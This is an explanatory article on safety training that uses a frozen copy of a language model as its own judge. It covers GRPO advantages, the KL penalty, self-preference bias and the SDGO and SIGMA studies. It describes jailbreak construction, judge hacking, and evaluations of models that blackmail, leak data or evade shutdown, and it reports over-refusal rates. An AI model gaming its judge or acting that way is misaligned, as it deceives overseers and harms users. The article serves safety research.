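# Using a frozen copy of the trained model as judge in safety training, and the risk of self-preference

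## The model, the judge and the frozen copy

Developers use reinforcement learning, among other methods, to train language models to handle harmful requests safely. The model answers a prompt, a rater scores the answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human raters are slow and expensive, so some developers instead use a second copy of the model, with its weights fixed, and prompt it to decide whether each answer is safe. The copy is cheap and always available. But the answers it scores closely resemble what it would write itself, and language models sometimes score such text higher than it deserves.

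In an example request from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Suppose the model recommends an app for this. The training program sends the request and the answer to the frozen copy and instructs it to decide whether the answer is safe. The copy outputs "no" and the program records a 0. On another attempt, the model declines and explains that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. The copy outputs "yes" and the program records a 1. If the copy had wrongly judged the first answer safe, training would have pushed the model towards recommending the app.

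The *policy* is the model being trained, which produces answers to prompts. The *reward* is the number assigned to an answer. A *judge* is a language model prompted to score answers, with its score used as the reward, and a *self-judge* is a judge that is a copy of the policy. A self-judge can be frozen, keeping its starting weights throughout training, or moving, with its weights updated as training goes on. The *reference model* is the frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. Researchers often use another model, a *measuring judge*, which never gives reward and only checks the results afterwards.

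### From scores to updates

A score alone is not enough to determine how much to change the policy, because a reward of 1 means little if every answer to that prompt gets a 1. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train an extra network, the value model, to predict the expected reward, and compare each score with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources because it drops the value model. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average.

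For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

that is, the score minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage, and lowers it where the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from changing a token's probability.

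Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the wifi request and the judge passes four. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1 and each failing answer gets −1. If the judge passes only one of the eight, the mean is 0.125, and the passing answer gets about +2.65 while each of the others gets about −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores vary little, a side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes.

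If all eight answers to a prompt are harmful and the judge fails them all, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the policy. If the judge wrongly passes one, that harmful answer receives +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight yes/no scores. A single false pass on a hard prompt therefore does more damage than you would expect from the judge's average accuracy.

Hard prompts of this kind are common in safety training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with yes/no safety rewards and found that half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. They also give the probability that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers. If the policy answers a prompt safely with probability p, it is

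1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per group and p = 0.5, nearly every group is mixed. At p = 0.05 only about a third are, and at p = 0.01 about 8%. GRPO therefore gets the least training signal on the prompts where the policy most needs correction, even with a perfect judge.

### The KL penalty

A policy that maximises a judge's score will learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. That includes better answers, but also odd text that the judge rates well for no good reason. *Judge hacking* occurs when the policy learns to produce such text, so that the score rises but the answers do not improve by the true standard.

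The usual restraint is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for drifting from the reference model. For each token in an answer, the training program compares the probability the policy gave it with the probability the reference model would have given it. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the cost per token as

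q − log q − 1, where q = (reference model's probability) / (policy's probability)

The penalty is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the penalty is about 0.19; if ten times as likely, it is about 1.4. The program multiplies the penalty by a coefficient (0.04 in that work) and subtracts the result from the quantity that training maximises. A larger coefficient keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

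The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whether or not the move makes it safer. If the reference model tends to answer the wifi request, the penalty pulls the policy back towards answering it. Chen and colleagues apply the penalty only to benign prompts, to stop the policy from refusing requests it used to help with.

### Two jobs for one copy

A frozen copy of the policy can thus do two quite different things during training, and it is easy to run them together.

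As an *anchor*, the frozen copy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The program gives it the request and the policy's answer and records the probability it assigns to each token of the answer, without having it assess whether the answer is safe. As a *judge*, the copy receives a new prompt that contains the request, the answer and an instruction to assess them, and the verdict it generates becomes the reward. This reward determines the direction in which training moves the policy, while the KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves from the frozen copy.

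The frozen copy's first job, as the reference for the KL penalty, is standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL term as part of the usual GRPO loss. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves the penalty out to give the policy more room to explore, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. But both train models for mathematics, and the second takes its rewards from a rule-based checker. Odd phrasing may well get a harmful answer past a language model, though it is unlikely to get a wrong answer past such a checker, so these papers are weak precedents for omitting the penalty in safety training.

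A developer can use the frozen copy as a judge with or without also using it as the anchor. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes an experiment with both. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether each proposed answer to a social-reasoning question was correct. A "yes" earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, and the same run used KL regularisation. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also uses "a frozen copy of the initial policy" as the judge, for medical and scientific questions, but its stated objective has no KL term. The safety system in *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the initial model as the anchor and the policy from one iteration earlier as the judge. Saying that a training run "uses a frozen copy" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the copy was the anchor,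 the judge or both.

One reason to use the reference model as the judge is to save memory. GRPO with a KL penalty already keeps two sets of weights in memory, one for the current policy and one for the reference model. A frozen self-judge has the same weights as the reference model, so in principle it needs no third set, though generating the verdicts still takes computing time. The other reason rests on an argument by Zhang and colleagues that language models are often better at telling good answers from bad than at producing good ones. If that holds for the task, a copy no more capable than the policy can still give it useful feedback.

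### How models came to grade models

Language models have provided safety feedback since at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The assistant wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, typically a pretrained language model, then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer better satisfied a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers used these choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, to train a preference model, which gave the reward. They found that too much training against the preference model could make the assistant harsh, or lead it to add stock reassurances to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

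Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested how good the labelling model has to be. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback; RLHF uses human feedback.) They trained the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLAIF. When a much larger PaLM 2 model supplied the labels, human raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of the model before RLAIF 71% of the time. When the labeller was the same size as the model being trained, the figure was 68%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The models trained with RLAIF also wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to like, and correcting for length reduced both figures to 59%.

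That near-tie is surprising, because the small labeller agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the large one. In 56% of pairs, it also chose the same position after the two summaries swapped places. Averaging its preferences over both orders presumably removed some of that position bias. The experiment does not quite show a model teaching itself, because the small labeller was a general instruction-tuned version of the model, while the policy started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

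In a second experiment, on helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues skipped the preference model and had the labeller rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The labeller and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (saved set of weights). Raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time. Since the KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point, the same weights seem to have served as both judge and reference model, in an algorithm older and simpler than GRPO. This is the closest early precedent for the frozen self-judge, but it concerns helpfulness. In the same work, AI feedback raised the share of harmless answers from 64% to 88%, but those labels came from the large model.

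Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change with the policy because they regarded a fixed reward model as a bottleneck. Their model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair, and the updated model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round. Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard chat benchmark, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The social-reasoning experiment adapts this scheme but freezes the judge's weights.

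### When a judge favours its own side

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines *self-preference* as a model rating its own outputs above other authors' texts when human annotators consider them equal in quality. "Self" here only identifies which model wrote the text. A judge can meet this definition without recognising its own writing or having any notion of itself.

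*Family preference* is self-preference extended to other models in the judge's family. A model family is a developer's line of models that share architecture, training data or starting weights, and *Play Favorites* (2025) suggests that such models might share a distinctive way of evaluating text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests for family preference by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge, to see whether a Qwen model's answer gets more support from a Qwen judge than from judges of other families. Comparing how one judge treats different candidates would not isolate family preference, because stronger models get more support from every judge.

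The same problem arises with a single model. A judge that picks its own answer nine times in ten may be biased, or it may simply write the better answer nine times in ten. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates the two with questions that have checkable answers, and finds that much of the self-preference of stronger models goes to answers that really are better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, put the distinction into a formula:

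bias = (share of cases where its own answer is worse) × (how often it picks that answer anyway) − (share where its own answer is better) × (how often it fails to pick it)

Suppose a judge's own answer is truly better in 70% of comparisons, and the judge picks it in 90% of those cases and in 40% of the cases where it is worse. The judge then wrongly picks its own answer in 12% of all comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 7%, a net bias of five percentage points. The net figure is smaller than the unearned credit because an unrelated failure to recognise good answers partly cancels it. Even the 12% may not be favouritism, since a judge that finds a question hard will sometimes pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also show the judge a similarly inferior answer by another model, against the same better rival, and count as self-preference only how much more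 often the judge picks its own answer.

In safety training with GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the policy, so answers by different authors don't compete. If a judge added the same bonus to every score in the group, the mean would rise by that bonus and the advantages would not change. Self-preference does harm when it raises the scores of some harmful answers more than others. With yes/no verdicts, the effect will nearly always be uneven, because leniency changes some verdicts from "no" to "yes" and leaves others unchanged. The quantity to watch is the *false-pass rate*, the share of bad answers that the judge accepts.

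The word "self" also becomes less accurate as training proceeds. A frozen self-judge is identical to the policy only until the first update. After that, it scores the outputs of a similar model, and how similar depends partly on the KL penalty.

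## Turning the model's own verdicts into a safety reward

At the start of training, a self-judge has the same weights as the policy, so if the policy gave harmful answers only because it couldn't tell that they were harmful, the judge would approve those answers and training would reinforce them. Self-judging should help mainly where the model recognises harm that it still produces. Several experiments suggest that this is common, though how common depends heavily on the model and the topic.

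### Recognising harm and still producing it

Ding and colleagues measured the gap between models' ability to identify harmful requests and their ability to resist them before building their training method, SDGO (Self-Discrimination-Guided Optimization). They used their tool ReNeLLM to turn requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, into 500 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword a request and nest it inside a harmless-looking task. Seven models answered each prompt and, separately, labelled it harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, labelled all the jailbreaks as harmful but withstood only 21% of them when answering. Nearly all the models showed a substantial gap.

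Every request in the test was harmful, so a model that calls everything harmful would also score 100%. The test also covers only requests, while a judge in training has to assess answers, and either can be easier to classify than the other. A heavily disguised request may get an answer with plain instructions for a crime, while a blunt request may get an answer in which only a few lines of code are harmful.

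*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) reports a broader comparison across five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Each of 140 scenarios came in two versions, one asking the model to identify a harm and the other asking for help in committing it. Bugaud counted how often a model clearly identified the harm in the first version and gave substantive help in the second. This happened in 4% of model-scenario pairs for human trafficking and 79% for the design of surveillance systems. The first version reveals that there is a harm to find, so these figures probably overstate what models notice unprompted. Gemma 3, one of the five models, was also the main grader, but a second grader agreed with about 95% of its verdicts on harmful help in a sample of 140 answers.

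Newer closed models gave harmful help much less often. Averaged over the seven topics, the rate was 12.6% for GPT-4.1 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. Bugaud tested Claude Opus 4.7 through GitHub's Copilot, so its rate includes the effect of any filters Copilot adds. A self-judge has little to correct in a model that already refuses nearly everything it recognises as harmful, at least on requests like these.

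Models seem to help with things they can identify as harmful partly because they often don't check for harm. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines harmless tasks that involve harmful material supplied by the user. Instructing models to make a safety check first reduced harmful responses in every model tested, to under 5% in several, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Instructing them to skip the check made little difference to most models, which suggests that they weren't making one by default.

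There is also evidence in models' internal activations, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies two distinct directions, one tracking whether a request is harmful and the other whether the model will refuse. Pushing the activations along the first direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the second tends to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two models that Ding and colleagues later trained.

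This is encouraging for self-judging, because a judge prompted to assess harm directly can use a harmfulness signal that is present in the policy but not reflected in its response. However, this only applies to jailbreaks that leave the signal intact. If an attack weakens the signal, a copy of the model given the same request may well fail to detect the harm too.

### SDGO's reward, step by step

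Ding and colleagues prompt the judge with a request and one answer, and ask whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is appropriate to the request. The first two verdicts determine a base score. If the answer is safe but not appropriate, the program multiplies the base score by −1.

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the answer | Base score | Final score if appropriate | Final score if inappropriate |
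|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, a clear refusal is safe and appropriate, so it scores 1. Recommending an app scores −1. A rambling answer about the history of wifi standards also scores −1, because although it is harmless, it ignores what is wrong with the request. Without the appropriateness check, the policy could score 1 by changing the subject. For a harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process, a useful answer scores 0.5 and a needless refusal scores −0.5.

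The multiplication has to skip harmful answers. The judge's instructions count every harmful answer as inappropriate, so multiplying would turn its −1 into +1 and reward the policy for the worst outcome in the table.

Next, GRPO turns the scores into advantages. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a harmful request, and the judge scores five at 1 and three at −1.

- The mean is (5 × 1 + 3 × −1) / 8 = 0.25.
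- The standard deviation is √(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.97.
- Each safe answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.97 ≈ +0.77.
- Each harmful answer gets (−1 − 0.25) / 0.97 ≈ −1.29.

Each harmful answer gets a stronger push because harmful answers are in the minority. One wrong verdict changes all eight values, because each depends on the group's mean and spread.

The table's scores are twice as large for harmful requests as for harmless ones, but GRPO removes most of the effect of that difference. Five scores of 0.5 and three of −0.5 have half the mean and half the standard deviation of five scores of 1 and three of −1, so both sets produce the same advantages, +0.77 and −1.29. The size of the scores matters only if the judge labels the same request differently depending on the answer shown with it.

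A wrong verdict on the request can also reverse the direction of training. Suppose a jailbreak makes the judge label both the request and a compliant answer as safe. The compliant answer then scores 0.5, while a refusal is treated as an unjustified rejection of a reasonable request and scores −0.5, so training would teach the policy to comply. If the judge misreads the request but still labels the compliant answer as harmful, both answers score −0.5 and training favours neither. Labelling a harmless request as harmful rewards refusal and penalises an ordinary helpful answer for failing to object.

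To discourage blanket refusal, Ding and colleagues mixed benign requests into the training data and wrapped some of them in the same jailbreak templates as the harmful ones. A policy that saw those templates only around harmful requests could learn to refuse any request that used them. Training ran for three rounds of 2,000 examples each, and after every round the updated policy became the judge.

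*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method for models that read images and text "self-rewarded", but it uses a different kind of reward. The policy labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and a program rewards labels that match ones GPT-5 produced earlier. A keyword search then checks whether the policy refused when it should have. Because the policy does not judge whether its own labels are correct, *SafeGRPO* provides no evidence about self-judges.

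### What SDGO achieved

The main test used 480 jailbreak prompts, made by combining 120 AdvBench requests with four attack methods. GPT-4o, from a different developer, graded the answers. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer (the attack success rate) fell from 81% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger outside model, which lowered the rates to 6% and 4%.

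All four attack methods had also appeared in training, although the individual test prompts had not. On a second test of 300 prompts with less familiar material, Qwen's overall rate fell from 51% to 3%, but two thirds of those prompts paired new harmful requests with attack methods from training. On the two entirely new methods, with 50 prompts each, the rate fell from 32% to 4% and from 20% to 0%. These drops are large, but they come from a small sample and a lower starting point.

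The first test also shows that Qwen2.5-7B often failed to act on harm it recognised. Before training, it gave harmful answers to 81% of the prompts. It had the harm correctly labelled for 62% of the prompts and answered them harmfully anyway, so it must have missed the harm in roughly another 19%. SDGO eliminated both kinds of harmful answer. Perhaps learning to refuse the requests it recognised as harmful generalised to the others. It may also have helped that the judge reads the answer as well as the request, and that its prompt is much more thorough than the simple labelling question, telling it to break nested tasks into parts and look for harm embedded in innocent ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

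Over-refusal rose somewhat. On 250 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from the XSTest benchmark, refusals went from 6% to 10% for Llama and from 2% to 6% for Qwen, or about ten extra refusals each. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers led to more refusals, at 12% and 17%. The test used a crude keyword list to detect refusals. The list includes "It's important to" as well as "I cannot", so a helpful answer with a caveat could count as a refusal. Ding and colleagues reject keyword lists for measuring attack success because such lists misclassify too many answers. The true rise might be smaller or larger than four points.

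In a follow-up experiment, they gave the trained Qwen model extra practice at labelling harmful requests, using 2,520 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its attack success rate on the less familiar prompts fell from 3% to 0%. The same practice did little for the original Qwen model, whose rate fell from 51% to 46% overall but rose on one of the four attacks. They conclude that SDGO ties the model's recognition of harm to its behaviour, so that improving one improves the other. That is plausible, but the drop from 3% to 0% represents only about nine answers. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) reports a more direct transfer in models that reason at length before answering. Training these models to verify safety also made their answers safer and made them a better starting point for GRPO.

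### SIGMA: one model writes the tasks and grades the answers

SDGO still depends on people to supply the harmful requests and the attacks. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, October 2026) removes most of that dependence. It starts from a Model Spec, a written description of how the model should behave, adapted partly from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The base model, Qwen3.6-27B, then generates its own training tasks, writes a rubric for each, and judges answers against both the rubric and the spec.

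The tasks come in pairs that differ in one decisive fact. In one pair, an AI system manages the data of an ecological monitoring project, and its retrieval gets faster if it keeps old data in its working context. The project lead approves an analysis that uses the old data. In the first version, the lead also allows the system to keep the data afterwards. In the second, the approval covers only that analysis. Keeping the data is correct in the first version but oversteps the authorisation in the second, so a policy can't score well on both by always being cautious or always being obliging.

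The same model checks each pair before it enters the training set. A sample good answer must pass the rubric, sample bad answers must fail the criteria they were meant to fail, and neither the rubric nor the good answer may contradict the spec. The model also attempts each task without seeing the spec, and the pair is kept only if the model fails at least one criterion. This process produced 14,274 prompts. When Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues trained the model on first drafts, without the checks and revisions, it did worse on most of their safety measures.

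During reinforcement learning the reward for an answer is

reward = (share of rubric criteria met) × (share of relevant spec sections followed)

The judge marks each criterion yes or no in a separate call. It does the same for each of the spec's 11 sections, after checking whether the section is relevant. It receives the final answer but not the reasoning that led to it. The reward is the fraction of criteria met multiplied by the fraction of relevant sections followed. An answer that meets five of six criteria and follows seven of eight relevant sections gets 0.83 × 0.875, or about 0.73, while one that meets no criteria or follows no relevant sections gets zero.

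With five to eight criteria per task and 11 sections, each answer needs roughly 16 to 19 calls to the judge. Training ran for 446 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, so the judge made about two million yes/no decisions.

The researchers also tried a simpler use of the judge. The model saw the spec and wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the program kept the one with the best rubric score among those that fully satisfied the spec. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the selected answers and the reasoning behind them, without reinforcement learning.

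Both versions trained only on single-turn conversations, but the main evaluations test the model as an agent. AgentHarm gives it tools and harmful tasks, and scores how much of each task it completes. Agentic Misalignment has it manage a company's email, where it discovers that it is about to be replaced, and measures how often it blackmails someone, leaks information or takes an action that leads to someone's death. InstrumentalEval measures how often a model pursues goals such as evading shutdown. Lower scores are better on all three.

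| Training | AgentHarm | Agentic Misalignment | InstrumentalEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| SIGMA, fine-tuning | 14.8 | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 9.0 | 28.9 |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning with the spec reward only | 26.7 | 16.0 | 43.4 |
| Spec reward only, on simpler self-written prompts | 16.4 | 25.1 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuning on spec-guided answers, no judge | 15.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |

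The fall on Agentic Misalignment is far too large to be noise. The AgentHarm scores have 95% intervals of four to five points either way, so the drop to 14.8 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Performance on harmless versions of the AgentHarm tasks stayed the same, and refusals on XSTest barely changed.

Dropping the rubric and rewarding only compliance with the spec raised the AgentHarm score from 22.6 to 26.7, but the intervals overlap heavily, so there may have been no real increase. The same kind of spec reward lowered the score to 16.4 when the model trained on a simpler set of prompts, so spec verdicts don't generally make a model more harmful. But the judge's broad verdicts seem not to have been enough to reduce harm on SIGMA's own tasks, where the right answer often depends on one detail. The rubric reward alone lowered the AgentHarm score to 16.1 but did little to reduce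 Agentic Misalignment.

The last row of the table matters most for assessing self-judging because it leaves out the judge. The model wrote one answer per prompt with the spec in view, then trained on those answers unfiltered. This produced most of the improvement. SIGMA's fine-tuned model did better still, but it used different prompts as well as a judge, so the judge may account for only part of the remaining difference. Much of the gain seems to come from having the model reason about a good specification and then training it to do so by default.

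The appendices suggest that SIGMA's judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues use one symbol for the base model, the judge, and the model that the KL penalty pulls the policy towards. But they also use it loosely for the model in training, so the judge's weights are probably fixed, but this isn't certain. The KL coefficient is 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so the policy is fairly free to move away from the judge.

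Outside models graded the safety evaluations: GPT-4o for AgentHarm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for Agentic Misalignment, GPT-5-nano for InstrumentalEval and Gemini 3.5 Flash for XSTest. None belongs to the Qwen family, so the improvements don't just reflect a judge's bias toward a closely related model. But the researchers did not test the training judge for self-preference.

### Good results from a biased judge

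The benchmarks measure the policy, not the judge, and a biased judge can still improve a policy. Results like these therefore don't show that the judge was fair, or even fair enough.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of safe answers and 10% of harmful ones, with a reward of 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Safe answers then earn 0.9 on average and harmful answers −0.8. If self-preference leads the judge to pass 30% of harmful answers instead, they earn −0.4 on average. That is still far below 0.9, so training continues to favour safe answers and benchmark scores are likely to improve. Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment likewise found that training with a small labeller was useful even though the labeller often disagreed with people.

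An average also doesn't show which kinds of harm the judge gets wrong. If most of the harmful answers it passes are of one kind, training may remove every other kind and leave that one unchanged or make it more common. A benchmark will reveal this only if it includes that kind of harm and its grader can recognize it. SDGO's 0% therefore supports only the claim that GPT-4o found essentially no harmful answers to jailbreaks built with four known methods.

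A high pass rate is also weak evidence, by itself, that the answers are good. In a pilot for one of the *SIGMA* comparisons, the model wrote answers with the spec in view, and the judge approved every answer in a sample of them. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues then dropped the filtering step as unnecessary. The answers may all have been good, but a lenient judge would have produced the same result.

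In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared self-judges with an outside grader over the course of safety training. They trained four small models on medical prompts, using methods that learn from labelled or paired answers rather than GRPO. Each model classified its own answers as accepting the request, responding with caution or refusing. GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for measurement, classified the same answers.

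Safety scores rose for all four models, but the models varied widely in how well they judged themselves. Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts stayed close to GPT-4o-mini's, while Mistral-7B consistently rated itself safer than GPT-4o-mini did. Meditron-8B, a medical model, had the largest safety gain after one round, from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless prompts that it refused or hedged on rose from 0.17 to 0.79. The safety score alone did not show this increase, and in later rounds Meditron's own verdicts understated how strict it had become.

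When Nghiem and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B judge Meditron and Mistral instead, the errors shrank, but the new judge overestimated how often the two models refused. This comparison doesn't isolate self-preference, because Mistral may be a lenient judge of borderline medical advice no matter who wrote it.

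## Whether to freeze the judge or let it change

Training changes the policy, so the developer has to decide whether a self-judge should change with it. *SIGMA*'s judge probably kept its starting weights, while SDGO replaced its judge with the updated policy after every round. Both produced safer models, so either choice can work, but the reward measures something different in each case and fails in different ways.

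### Three options

With a frozen judge, the reward measures whether the starting model, given the judging prompt, would approve the answer. The judge's standard and its mistakes stay the same throughout training. If it wrongly passes harmful instructions written as fiction, the policy can learn to exploit that mistake at any point in the run. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against frozen judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve.

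A refreshed judge gets a new copy of the policy's weights at intervals and stays fixed in between, so the reward measures approval by the policy as of the last refresh. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a version of this in chemistry in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*. The policy predicts the product of a reaction, for example, and a fixed copy scores the prediction by how well it can recover the original ingredients from the predicted product. In the next phase the two directions swap, and both copies start from the improved weights. The risk is that any errors the policy learns in one round are copied into the judge for the next.

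The third option is a judge that changes alongside the policy. In the simplest version, the current policy grades its own answers without being trained to grade well. A more ambitious version also trains the judge, which can share the policy's weights or be a separate model. Because the judge keeps changing in both versions, a rising score can mean better answers or a more lenient judge. Without outside labels, the policy and judge can agree more and more while both get worse.

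### Reasons for freezing

Kong and colleagues freeze the copy within each phase for efficiency and to keep the reward stable. If the judge changes during training, an answer that once scored high may later score low, and the policy then has to unlearn what it learned.

A fixed judge also makes scores comparable across the run. Suppose a frozen judge passes 95% of safe answers and 10% of harmful ones. If the policy goes from 50% safe answers to 80%, the pass rate rises from 52.5% to 78%. If the policy instead stays at 50%, but the judge changes during training and starts passing 60% of harmful answers, the pass rate rises to 77.5%. The training log looks almost the same as it would if the policy had improved.

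Freezing the judge matters more for monitoring the run than for the learning itself, since a uniform shift in scores leaves GRPO's updates unchanged. Developers also use the scores to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. With a frozen judge, the share of harmful answers that pass can still rise because the policy starts writing different ones, but developers can rule out a change in the judge as the cause.

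Freezing also breaks a feedback loop. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a few answers that give drug recipes as a story. Training makes such answers more likely, and if the judge and policy share weights, the same updates may make the judge more likely to approve them, which would raise their rewards further. The loop could also make both stricter, so that the policy refuses more and the judge rates more requests as harmful. It's unclear how strong either effect is in language models. The evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately suggests that a policy could become more compliant without getting worse at recognising harm.

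A clearer example of the loop comes from self-driving. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compares two critics that decide whether to keep each new version of a driving policy, one refreshed on its own labels and the other on true labels. It checks both against a sealed judge outside the loop. After one generation, the self-labelled critic differed from the sealed judge by 0.095, and the critic refreshed on true labels differed by 0.045. When the self-labelled critic made the decisions, every repetition of the experiment ended up keeping a policy worse than the one it replaced. Driving is very different from safety judgements about text, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to driving.

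### What LoRA saves

The remaining reason is cost, and it is strongest when training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instead of changing a large weight matrix W, LoRA leaves it alone and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + s·BA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. Together, these small matrices make up an *adapter*. With the adapter on, the model is the current policy. With it off, the model is exactly the one that training started from, so a single set of large weights can serve as policy, reference model and frozen judge.

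In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rank-16 adapters on seven matrices per layer, adding about 42 million weights, or half a percent of the model. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes about 84 MB, while a second full copy of the model would take about 16 GB. They used one loaded model as both policy and judge by switching its instructions. They don't describe how they recovered the original weights for their frozen judge, but switching off the adapter would recover them.

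If the policy already starts with an adapter from an earlier training stage, the developer has to merge that adapter into the main weights first. Otherwise, switching off the adapter to get the frozen judge will also remove what the model learned in the earlier stage.

With LoRA, a self-judge needs less memory than a separate judge, but that is a weak reason to freeze it. A refreshed judge needs only a saved copy of the adapter, another 84 MB, and a judge that is the current policy needs no extra weights.

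### A fixed and a changing self-judge compared

Stranges and Yang also compared the two kinds of self-judge directly. Their judge writes a sentence or two on what an answer leaves out. A separate model converts the answer and the criticism into vectors, and their cosine similarity is the score, on the theory that criticism of a nearly complete answer will resemble the answer. If nothing is missing, the score is 1. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO to raise the probability of the highest-scoring answer relative to the losing one.

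One run used the frozen reference model as the judge, and another used the current policy. A third used ordinary ratings from 1 to 10, and a fourth used a random judge. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of the original model.

| Judge | Fall in training loss | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0011 | 49.9% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.0020 | 50.1% |
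| "What is missing", changing judge | 0.0033 | 51.3% |
| "What is missing", fixed judge | 0.0059 | 52.0% |

The loss fell almost twice as far with the fixed judge, but this is weak evidence that the answers got better. For each pair of answers, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β[log(p_w / r_w) − log(p_l / r_l)])

where σ is the logistic function, p and r are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the winner (w) and the loser (l), and β is 0.1 in these runs. The loss therefore measures how well the policy fits the judge's choices, whether or not those choices are right. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be easy to fit. A fixed judge is probably easier to fit than a changing one simply because its preferences stay the same, so its loss could fall further even if both judges were equally accurate.

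The changes are also tiny. At the start, the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, so a fall of 0.0059 is less than 1%. This means the policy's odds of writing the winner rather than the loser rose by roughly 12%, compared with 7% with the changing judge. With a random judge, the policy has nothing to learn, yet the loss still fell by 0.0011, which gives some idea of the noise.

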